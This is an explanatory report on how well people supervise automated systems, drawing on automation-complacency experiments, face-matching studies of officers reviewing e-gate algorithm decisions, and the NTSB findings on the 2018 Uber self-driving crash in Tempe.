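E-gates gather information, analyse it, choose whether to admit the traveller and open the door. Software could instead compare the faces and leave the decision to an officer. In a 2014 meta-analysis, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss, Onnasch and colleagues examined whether automating more of these stages helps or harms people's performance. The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

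The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to +1. Across 16 experiments, performance improved with more automation as long as the system worked (an average of +0.51). In the nine experiments where the system broke down and people had to take over, performance was worse after more automation (−0.34). People's awareness of what the system was doing also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29). The method ranked conditions instead of measuring the differences between them, so these numbers give the direction of the effect but not how many more failures people miss.

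The pattern was stronger in experiments that compared a system for analysing information with one that also chose the action. In these experiments, the average was +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. Only two experiments contributed to the second figure, so it is a reason to test whether officers do better when the software leaves the decision to them, but not yet good evidence that they would.

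Participants in these experiments had to resume a task by hand after the automation stopped supporting them, much as officers do when a bank of gates fails and travellers go to passport desks. A false match is different because the gate continues to work normally. The results are therefore better evidence of how well an officer could take over from the gates than of whether the officer would detect a wrong acceptance.

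Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should build principles from observations of real work. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, which supports their caution. Their objection has less force for a monitoring officer than for the crew of a complicated plant, because watching a row of gates is a fairly simple task. But it still applies to staffing, noise, managers' priorities and the other conditions that inspectors found at British airports.

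### When looking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency". In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they wrote that calling someone complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". A person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them continuously, so even someone who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some failures. A miss therefore does not prove that the person was careless.

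The flight experiment shows how this can happen. An undetected fault stayed visible for ten seconds. If someone looks at the gauges at regular intervals of *T* seconds, with *T* at least ten, and recognises every fault they see, the share they catch is:

10 ÷ *T*

Looking every 30 seconds would catch a third of the faults. The participant would have to look every 12.5 seconds to catch 80%. Whether looking that often is worthwhile depends on how much the joystick and fuel tasks suffer and how serious a missed fault is.

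A similar calculation applies to the officer. Let *p* be the chance that an accepted traveller is an impostor, *d* the chance that the officer recognises an impostor on looking, *V* the value of stopping one and *c* the cost of a look. Looking is worthwhile when:

*p* × *d* × *V* > *c*

In the earlier example, there was one lookalike for every 1.9 million accepted travellers. If an officer would recognise 60% of the lookalikes and each look takes one second, the officer would spend about 880 hours looking for each impostor stopped. An officer with other duties might reasonably decide that this isn't worthwhile. If a hundred times as many lookalikes were trying to get in, it would take about nine hours. The right amount of checking therefore depends heavily on the number of impostors, which border agencies do not know.

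Parasuraman's experiments can answer part of this objection. The group with variable reliability caught far more faults without doing significantly worse on the joystick or fuel tasks. If the constant-reliability groups had looked at the gauges less in order to do better on those tasks, their performance there should have been better, but it wasn't. This suggests that they checked the gauges too little. But the researchers had told everyone to concentrate on the manual tasks, and with so few participants, the test could have missed small gains in those tasks.

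*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addressed the dispute by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this type. The best strategy was the same however reliable the software was. According to the model, people in an earlier experiment who used automation with constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made them less so.

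This result supports both sides. If the best strategy does not depend on reliability, groups that monitor differently cannot all be following it, so at least some people in such experiments must be checking too much or too little. But the improvement over time makes complacency a doubtful explanation for poor detection. People may instead have still been learning how to divide their attention.

An experiment can distinguish complacency from reasonable checking only if it measures how often people look, for example with an eye tracker, and compares that with a calculated optimal rate. The researchers must set the penalty for a miss and the value of the other tasks in advance, and tell participants both. They also need to know whether people recognise a failure when they look, since someone who looks often enough but doesn't notice the failure has a problem other than complacency. The 1992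 report gives detection rates, reaction times and performance on the other tasks, but doesn't record where participants looked.

The distinction affects what a border agency should do. If officers look less often than their task warrants, training or a change of routine might help. If they already divide their time sensibly and still miss too many impostors, the agency has to give them fewer gates, fewer other duties or a better indication of whom to check.

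### Remedies that researchers have tried

Mackworth found that detection improved with shorter watches, breaks, feedback, a telephone call in the middle of a session and, in the short term, amphetamines. Rotating officers every 20 to 30 minutes, as Frontex suggests, is the obvious practical way to shorten watches. It can prevent much of the decline in detection within a stint, but it cannot make a rested officer better at comparing faces or give them more than a second or two per traveller. Feedback would be harder to arrange because the agency does not know which acceptances were wrong.

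Varying the software's reliability had the largest effect in the 1992 report, and the effect lasted for the full two hours. An airport could not sensibly do the same by making its gates less accurate for part of the day, because they would admit more impostors or refuse more genuine travellers. Bainbridge had already warned against raising the failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. Inserted test images, which airports use in bag screening, avoid the added errors because they give the person more cases to find without changing the machine.

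Temporarily giving the task back to people is more practical. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* describes an experiment with three 30-minute sessions, in which participants took over an automated engine display for ten minutes in the middle of the second session before the software resumed control. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that returning control this way can prevent complacency. The experiment left only about 40 minutes after the handback to see whether any benefit lasted, which is shorter than many of the stints inspectors recorded at British gates.

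Bainbridge had similarly suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. At a border, officers could alternate between the monitoring screen and a passport desk, where they make the identity decision themselves. Swapping with an assistant, as Frontex suggests, would give them a rest from the screen but much less practice at comparing faces.

Reducing the other work helps too, at least at first. In the 1992 report's earlier experiment, participants who monitored the gauges by hand responded faster, and tended to be more accurate, when software took over tracking or fuel management. Much of this advantage disappeared over four rounds as people became practised at all three tasks. An officer who has logged gate faults for years may likewise be less distracted by each one than a newcomer, but someone else still has to watch the gates during a fault that takes 15 minutes to fix.

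Practice with failures looks more promising than instructions to be careful. People who meet failures during training are less complacent when they later use the same kind of aid. This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that simple practice is not enough. A new officer who spends an hour with a superuser at a gate that works correctly mainly learns that the gate works. Training that included false matches would at least show officers what they are supposed to find. Experiencing a single failure can change how much people trust a system, so even a few false matches might have an effect, but months of correct acceptances could wear it away. To find out whether the effect lasts, an agency would have to test officers again long after the training, while they were doing the rest of their job.

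## Face-matching experiments: officers alone and officers shown the algorithm's answer

Training officers on examples of false matches only helps if they can recognise one. Two similar strangers can be hard to tell apart even after a long look. Psychologists have measured how well people match unfamiliar faces, both on their own and when an algorithm's answer is already on the screen.

### Passport officers without an algorithm

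In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked officers who issue passports to compare people in front of them with photographs on ID cards. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. In a second test they did no better than students, and on a standard face-matching test they did no better than the general public. Some officers were very accurate, but neither length of service nor training predicted which ones.

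This is the closest evidence to the work of an officer at a passport desk, because the officers were professionals looking at live people. It overestimates how well a monitoring officer would perform, because that officer looks at most travellers briefly or not at all.

Mueller and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which German passport officers matched faces better than novices, but officers with longer service did worse. Initial training may therefore have helped the officers more than practice did.

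Older photographs make face matching harder, and a passport photograph can be ten years old. Fysh's doctoral thesis, *Time Pressure and Human-Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2017), reviews an experiment in which people recognised about 90% of genuine pairs when both photographs were taken on the same day, but about 70% when they were taken several months apart.

### Picking a face from a list

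Passport offices also use face recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. Software searches existing passport photographs for the applicant's face and shows an officer the closest matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested how well people use these candidate lists. A commercial algorithm searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned eight candidates for each applicant. In half of the trials, the researchers replaced one candidate with an older photograph of the applicant.

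Thirty-six students gave the right answer for 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. A second experiment compared 24 passport staff who review such lists, seven specialist facial examiners and 48 untrained people. The review staff checked about 60 lists a day at work but did no better than the untrained group. The examiners were more accurate by 20 percentage points. Fysh gives error rates of 31% for the examiners and 52% for the review staff.

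White and colleagues concluded that human error could halve the accuracy of the whole system. In a benchmark test, the algorithm put the right person among its top eight candidates about 90% of the time, but people then made the wrong decision on about half of the candidate lists.

Checking a candidate list is harder than checking the single pair of faces at an ordinary e-gate, because there are nine possible answers and the algorithm has picked the most similar strangers out of a million. The 50% error rate therefore does not apply to gates that perform verification. It is more relevant to a contactless gate that searches a gallery and refers unclear cases to an officer.

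### Two seconds, long sessions and rare impostors

People with no time limit usually take five or six seconds to compare two faces, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025). An officer monitoring ten busy gates has one or two seconds per traveller.

The shorter time reduces accuracy more for some faces than for others. In one of the earlier experiments, people judged about 60% of pairs correctly when they saw each pair for a fifth of a second, and nearly 90% when they had two seconds or no limit. In others, people did worse with two seconds than with eight or ten. Professional facial examiners also did worse with two seconds than with thirty.

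Hua and colleagues then showed 129 people in the United States difficult pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Their averages imply that the accuracy of people working alone rose only slightly with more time, from about 63% at two seconds to 68% at ten, when guessing would give 50%.

Fysh found that people became worse at detecting mismatched pairs as a session went on because they increasingly answered "same person". In earlier experiments he reviews, accuracy on mismatched pairs fell to around 50% in long sessions. Alenezi, Bindemann, Fysh and Johnston (2015) reported that neither enforced rest nor switching desks maintained accuracy in a long face-matching task. Rotating officers may therefore help them notice alarms and tailgating more than it helps them notice impostors.

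People also tend to miss mismatches when mismatches are rare. Papesh and Goldinger found this low-prevalence effect, and Mueller and colleagues report that it also occurs among professionals. Border officers rarely find an impostor. Fysh cites parliamentary figures showing that Border Force detected 1,013 travellers with fraudulently obtained genuine passports in 2015–16. If that covers one year, it is fewer than three a day for the whole country, though it excludes travellers who were not caught.

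### When the algorithm's answer is right or wrong

An officer who looks at someone the gate has accepted already knows what the algorithm decided. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human-computer interaction in face matching*, imitated this by printing "same", "different" or "unresolved" beside pairs of photographs. Each of their three experiments had 30 students and 210 pairs, of which 15 were mismatches. One photograph in each pair was a controlled portrait and the other came from a student ID card. In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved".

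The researchers told participants in the first experiment to ignore the labels, and those in the second to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave a similar test on paper to 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the results of 343. The test had 12 difficult pairs, half of which were mismatches. One group saw no labels, a second was told that the labels came from a computer, and a third was told that they came from a person. The labels were right half the time.

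Each combination of faces and label corresponds to something that can happen at a gate:

| Share of correct answers | Impostor the gate refused | Impostor the gate accepted | Genuine traveller the gate accepted | Genuine traveller the gate refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to ignore labels | 69% | 61% | 81% | 72% |
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to check labels | 70% | 48% | 85% | 66% |
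| Howard and colleagues | 83% | 75% | 72% | 66% |

Wrong labels lowered accuracy in every case, even when participants were told to ignore them. The instruction to check the labels, which is closest to a monitoring officer's duty, produced the worst result for impostors wrongly labelled as matches. Students given that instruction caught fewer than half of these impostors.

Students told to check the labels accepted 30% of mismatched pairs even when those pairs were correctly labelled "different". A referrals officer who judged only by the face could therefore admit an impostor whom the gate had refused. Howard and colleagues warn that staff may get used to explaining away refusals, since most have innocent causes.

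In their third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann tried to build participants' trust in the labels by giving feedback at the start and including no wrong labels in the first two-thirds of the session. Once wrong labels appeared, accuracy was 39 percentage points lower for wrongly labelled mismatches than for correctly labelled ones. The gap for matching pairs was 25 points. This design is closer to an officer's experience of a reliable gate, but each student saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch, so the 39-point gap depends on 30 judgements.

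### A change of criterion

A wrong label could do harm in two ways. It could draw people's attention away from the faces, which would lower their sensitivity. Or people could see the faces just as well but need less evidence to agree with the label, which would change their criterion.

Criterion can be measured on the same scale as d′. If H is the share of mismatched pairs that people call "different" and F is the share of matching pairs that they call "different", then:

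c = ½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher c means that someone is readier to say "different". Howard and colleagues reported both measures. For Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, the group averages in the table above, together with those for "unresolved" labels, give approximate values:

| Label on the screen | Sensitivity (d′), Fysh and Bindemann | Criterion (c), Fysh and Bindemann | Sensitivity (d′), Howard and colleagues | Criterion (c), Howard and colleagues |
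|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same" | 0.99 | −0.54 | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| None or "unresolved" | 1.14 | −0.07 | 1.39 | 0.16 |

In both experiments, the label shifted the criterion much more clearly than sensitivity. Howard and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity between their groups and concluded that labels bias the decision without distracting people from the faces. Labels from a computer and labels from a person had almost the same effect, although volunteers were more inclined to distrust another person's ability to identify faces than a computer's.

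Telling officers to look harder is unlikely to remove the bias, because they may already be looking properly. Hiding the algorithm's answer until they have decided for themselves would address it directly.

### Better than alone, worse than the algorithm

In those experiments the labels were wrong far more often than a modern gate is. Carragher and Hancock (2022) used more accurate labels in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. In five online experiments, people in Britain judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with an algorithm's answer. Half of the pairs showed two different people. Control groups judged both sets alone.

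The algorithm that produced the labels had made no mistakes on these faces, so the researchers created errors by reversing its answer on selected pairs. In most experiments they chose the pairs closest to its threshold, where a real system would be most likely to make a mistake.

| Algorithm's accuracy | Person alone | Person shown the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 97.6%, answer only | 75.5% | 83.5% |
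| 97.6%, answer and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9%, accuracy known to participants | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9%, accuracy not known | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5%, wrong on pairs people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5%, wrong on pairs people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| 54.8%, accuracy known to participants | 73.9% | 73.6% |

People improved with every accurate algorithm, but every group remained well below the accuracy of the algorithm alone because they often overruled its correct answers. The poor algorithm did not measurably reduce their accuracy, even in a version of the experiment where they did not know how poor it was, so they were not following its labels blindly.

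In the first experiment, correct labels raised accuracy by 14 percentage points on matching pairs and 3 points on mismatched pairs, compared with the same pairs judged without labels. Wrong labels lowered accuracy by 5 points on matching pairs and 15 points on mismatched pairs. These two decreases are rough estimates because only four pairs ever had a wrong label, but the larger one was for the mistake that matters most at a gate, accepting two different people as the same person.

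Sensitivity rose from 1.67 to 2.34 in this experiment, whereas Howard and colleagues had found no increase. The results are consistent because Howard's labels were right only half the time, so following them could not help anyone separate matches from mismatches. Carragher and Hancock's labels were nearly always right, so leaning towards them improved the combined result whether or not people became better at comparing the faces. The overall criterion moved slightly towards "same", but it also did so in the control group, so the algorithm was not the cause.

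The experiment with easy errors tested a common argument for human supervision, that algorithms sometimes make mistakes anyone would notice. Fysh and Bindemann cite reports of British gates accepting men as women. Carragher and Hancock expected people to correct such errors and so outperform the algorithm. Participants working alone had been right about these pairs at least 89% of the time, but accuracy on them fell when the algorithm gave the wrong answer, and the group was again less accurate than the algorithm.

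Hua and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with an algorithm that was 92.3% accurate. Participants gave an answer, saw the algorithm's, and could then change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, with the largest gain after two-second views, but it fell on the pairs that the algorithm got wrong. People who had been certain of a right answer switched to the algorithm's wrong one in only 7% of these cases, but an officer who has had a second to look at a face will rarely be certain. People who had been guessing switched from a right answer to the wrong one in 33%.

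### A thousand decisions

Suppose that the 97.6% accurate algorithm makes 1,000 decisions. It gets 976 right and 24 wrong. A reviewer now sees each answer and corrects half of the errors, which adds 12 right decisions. To end at the 83.5% that people achieved in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, the reviewer must also have reversed 153 correct answers:

976 + 12 − 153 = 835

| Who decides | Right | Wrong |
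|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 755 | 245 |
| Algorithm alone | 976 | 24 |
| Person shown the algorithm's answer | 835 | 165 |
| A better reviewer, who corrects 12 errors and reverses 5 correct answers | 983 | 17 |

The assumption that the reviewer corrects half of the errors hardly affects the result. To finish with 835 correct answers, the reviewer would have had to reverse 165 correct answers if they had corrected all 24 errors, or 141 if they had corrected none.

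More generally, let *e* be the algorithm's error rate, *k* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *r* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer reverses. Review improves overall accuracy only if:

*e* × *k* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

The more accurate the algorithm, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve its results. If the algorithm's error rate is 2.4% and the reviewer corrects half of the errors, the reviewer can reverse at most 1.2% of the correct answers before review adds more errors than it removes. With an error rate of 0.1% and the same correction rate, the limit is about one in 2,000.

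Border agencies, however, do not weigh all mistakes equally, as overall accuracy does. Stopping a genuine traveller delays them by a few minutes, while admitting an impostor may be serious. An agency might therefore accept many wrongful stops for each impostor caught, but impostors are so rare that the number would be enormous. With one lookalike for every 1.9 million accepted travellers, as in the earlier example, an officer who stopped 1% of genuine travellers and 60% of lookalikes would stop about 32,000 genuine travellers for each lookalike caught. An officer judging by faces alone would have to let nearly everyone through to keep the queue moving, and would then miss most lookalikes.

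### Showing the score

An officer might use a similarity score to decide which acceptances to check more closely. Mueller and colleagues tested this with an algorithm that made no errors. They showed 160 pairs of men's faces, 10% of them mismatches, to two groups of Londoners (54 and 56 people). Participants judged each pair on their own, then again after seeing the algorithm's answer. One group saw a score, rescaled so that the threshold was 0.5, and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch".

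People who saw only the algorithm's answer and people who saw scores improved by about the same amount. Nobody reached 100%, although they could have by following the algorithm every time. People who saw only the answer became more willing to say "match". This shift appeared within the first 40 pairs and affected even the judgements they made before seeing the algorithm's answer for that pair. People who saw scores shifted less. They also changed their confidence more when the score was far from the threshold, while the other group changed theirs by the same amount however far the score was from it.

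Mueller and colleagues sensibly recommend always showing the score, but the algorithm in their experiment was never wrong, so they could not test whether scores help people catch its errors. Carragher and Hancock included errors and gave them scores close to the threshold, which should have been a useful warning, but they found no significant benefit from the scores.

### False matches from commercial algorithms

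*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence so far that people can recognise an algorithm's real mistakes. The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on photographs of about 2,000 people and collected pairs of different people whom each algorithm had matched. They left out twins. 801 untrained volunteers each judged nine false matches and three genuine matches from one algorithm, without seeing its answer and with no time limit.

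The researchers grouped the false matches by how strict a threshold they would pass. Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs in the most lenient group (false match rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000) and 21% in the strictest (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000). Their sensitivity fell from 1.81 to 1.24. The researchers write in their discussion that detection dropped by more than half, but in their results it fell only from 91.5% to 79%, while the share of missed errors more than doubled.

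Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict thresholds can increase risk in systems that rely on human review, because the remaining errors are harder to spot. But strict thresholds also leave far fewer errors. In 100,000 comparisons between different people, about 90 would fall in the lenient range and 0.9 in the strict one. Reviewers who missed 8.5% of the 90 would let nearly eight through, while those who missed 21% of the 0.9 would let through about 0.2. The stricter threshold is still much safer, although the human check contributes less to that safety.

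The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine pairs. These were the weakest matches that still passed the strict threshold, so ordinary travellers would be rejected less often. Three-quarters of all the pairs were mismatches, which probably also encouraged volunteers to say "different". At a border almost no pairs are mismatches, and volunteers who saw one false match among thousands of genuine ones would probably have caught a far smaller share of the false matches.

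The researchers also suggest that, before buying an algorithm, agencies consider how easily people can spot its errors. In the strictest range, the share of errors that volunteers missed was nearly twice as high for one of the four algorithms as for another. The idea is promising, but each algorithm contributed only three pairs to that range, so the difference may come from those particular faces.

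### From photographs to a row of gates

All the experiments with labels used still photographs, mostly judged by students or people recruited online. An officer who can see the traveller has more information, but in White and colleagues' 2014 test with live people, professionals still accepted 14% of the wrong photographs. Their results also suggest that students are a reasonable substitute for ordinary passport officers, though not for facial examiners.

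The low stakes are a harder objection to dismiss. Carragher and Hancock paid each participant £2.50, and wrongly accepting a match harmed nobody. Officers who fear missing a dangerous person might demand stronger evidence before accepting a match, but that would change only their criterion, not their ability to tell faces apart.

Other differences make the experiments overstate how well monitoring officers detect impostors. Participants judged one pair at a time and had to answer before moving on, whereas an officer can let hundreds of travellers pass without comparing any of them. Mismatches made up between 7% and 75% of the pairs, so participants knew that there were some to find. A detection rate from these experiments is best read as the chance that someone recognises an impostor after deciding to look. An officer who examines only some travellers will detect a smaller share of impostors.

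The labels are a more awkward problem, because Fysh and Bindemann and Howard's group chose which ones would be wrong without regard to whether a real algorithm would confuse the faces. Real errors tend to involve people who look alike. Carragher and Hancock found that people and an algorithm struggled with some of the same pairs, but the overlap was much weaker for mismatches (a correlation of −0.27 between human accuracy and the algorithm's score) than for matches (0.56). People therefore have some information about impostors that the algorithm lacks, but it is hard to get them to use it without also overruling the algorithm when it is right.

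### Selected experts and independent judgements

Agencies could improve human review by choosing better reviewers. Carragher and Hancock report that individual passport officers scored from 57% to 95% on face matching in White and colleagues' 2014 research, so a test would be a better guide than length of service for choosing them. Some people, known as super-recognisers, are exceptionally good at matching faces without special training.

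Facial examiners are also reliably better than ordinary staff, but they have usually been both selected and trained, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. The 2015 comparison included only seven examiners. In training, they learn to compare features one by one instead of relying on an overall impression. Edakoth and colleagues note that even inexperienced people can improve when told to concentrate on particular features. Comparing features this way takes time, which a referrals officer may have but a monitoring officer does not.

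Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found that the average participant using the algorithm again did worse than the algorithm alone, but a relatively skilled subgroup using it did better than either they or the algorithm did alone. Participants who trusted automation more gained more from the algorithm's help. Good reviewers therefore seem to need confidence in the algorithm as well as skill with faces.

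The other approach, which researchers call fusion, is to collect the person's judgement before they see the algorithm's and combine the two with a formula. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, found that fusion helps most when the person and the algorithm are similarly accurate. Combining the algorithm with only selected people was more accurate than using the algorithm alone or combining it with everyone.

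The figures from Carragher and Hancock's first experiment can illustrate why. The algorithm had a d′ of 3.96 and the average person 1.67. If their errors were independent and each judgement had the best possible weight, the combined sensitivity would be:

√(3.96² + 1.67²) = 4.30

With a neutral criterion, errors would fall from 24 to about 16 in every 1,000 decisions. Equal weights would produce about 23 errors, removing almost all of the benefit. If the person's d′ were only 1.0, equal weights would produce about 40, and the agency would do better to leave that person out. The real gains would be smaller because people and algorithms find some of the same faces difficult.

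Border Force could try having officers at the referrals desk, who already decide on each traveller, record a judgement about the face before the screen shows why the gate refused the person. Many refusals have nothing to do with faces, so the referral alone would not reveal the algorithm's answer. Doing the same for everyone at the gates would be much more expensive. At five or six seconds per comparison, one officer could judge about 11 travellers a minute, while ten busy gates admit 40 a minute. The agency would need about four skilled officers for every ten gates, all comparing faces without a break.

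## The Tempe crash: a safety driver with seconds to act

On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash using the car's sensor data and video of the driver. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the failure of a human supervisor in far more detail than any account of a border gate.

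### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its software classified each object the sensors detected, then predicted where the object would go.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes this to an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
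| 4.2 | Changes back to a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, registers an emergency and holds back from braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
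| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Takes the wheel, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers also had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers to expect them.

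When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking and to give the driver time to take over. But the car gave no alert when the delay began. It alerted the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

The system could in principle have warned the driver earlier. Within three seconds the software had classified the same object as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and engineers could have made such changes trigger an alert. But this would have produced more false alarms, and drivers who hear too many may start to ignore them.

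### What an attentive driver could have done

While the car was moving, the driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, on the previous lap, along the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. Streaming records show that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction then.

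The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It allowed for the possibility that such a driver would notice Herzberg only after leaving a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact and 74 metres away. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph, and the board appears to have subtracted this from the 3.9 seconds to get the lower figure. That is cautious, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same point. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of:

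*v*² ÷ 2*a* = 19.7² ÷ (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 metres

A driver who saw Herzberg at 74 metres would therefore have had 53 metres, or about 2.7 seconds, before having to brake fully. When the actual driver looked up, the car was about 18 metres from Herzberg and could no longer stop in time.

Visibility was probably good enough for the safety driver to see Herzberg in time to react. In a police test on the same road at night, an officer in the driver's seat could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew someone would be there, so an ordinary driver would probably have noticed Herzberg later. But even at a third of the officer's distance, a driver would have had about two seconds to react.

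*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The board's figures are largely enough to answer this for a driver who is watching the road, but they don't show how likely a person is to be watching after completing the same route 73 times, as this driver had.

### What the company had removed

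The board named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

The board called the driver's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", citing research that included Parasuraman's complacency experiments. This explanation is plausible, but one crash cannot prove it. She had put her phone in place before the trip began, which looks more like a habit than a lapse of attention. The habit might have developed over months of uneventful driving. Earlier video could have shown whether it did, but investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any video of her.

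Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban and dismissed nine of them. Because checks were rare, that number is a poor measure of how many drivers used their phones, but managers should have known from it that some did. This driver had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for late 2017. Without regular checks, her record was weak evidence that she watched the road.

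Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave drivers a tablet that made recording easier and combined the two jobs, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. The NTSB found that the change gave the driver more to do and removed someone who could have spotted a hazard. A second person might also have become complacent, but would probably have noticed a television programme playing on the driver's phone.

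The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard car with the system also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

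After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so both systems could run together and went back to two people per car. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

### Who took the blame

In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons (Jones Day, 2019), but she said that police should investigate the driver further (Fortune, 2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

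Prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent. By then Uber had announced the sale of its self-driving unit for $4 billion (BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023)).

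*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers a way to understand this outcome. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technological system. Elish developed the idea from aviation and nuclear accidents and applied it to Tempe before the board had finished its investigation.

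Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The harm came to light slowly, and months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of it. In Tempe, by contrast, video of the driver looking down appeared within days. The police chief soon told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

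The case fits Elish's concept only partly. The driver had a brake, a steering wheel, a clear view and enough time, so she had more than "limited control" over the outcome. Uber's technology was also blamed, since the board described its failures at length and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state.

The criminal case is a closer match. An attentive driver could have prevented the death, and the company probably could have too by keeping the Volvo's braking switched on, but only the driver was prosecuted. The driver's guilty plea does not determine whether others share responsibility, though Gizmodo's *Human Pleads Guilty in First Ever Self-Driving Pedestrian Death* treated it as settling who was to blame.

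### From the driver's seat to a remote desk

Some companies have since removed the safety driver. Their cars rely on remote assistance, in which staff in an office give guidance when the car's software cannot determine how to proceed. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how this works, and his office summarised their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Remote staff generally advise the software and do not steer or brake. At Waymo, which runs robotaxis, only a US-based team can move a car remotely, and only after it has stopped (The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Waymo said its staff had never had to do so on US roads (Interaksyon's report of the same title, 2026). Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

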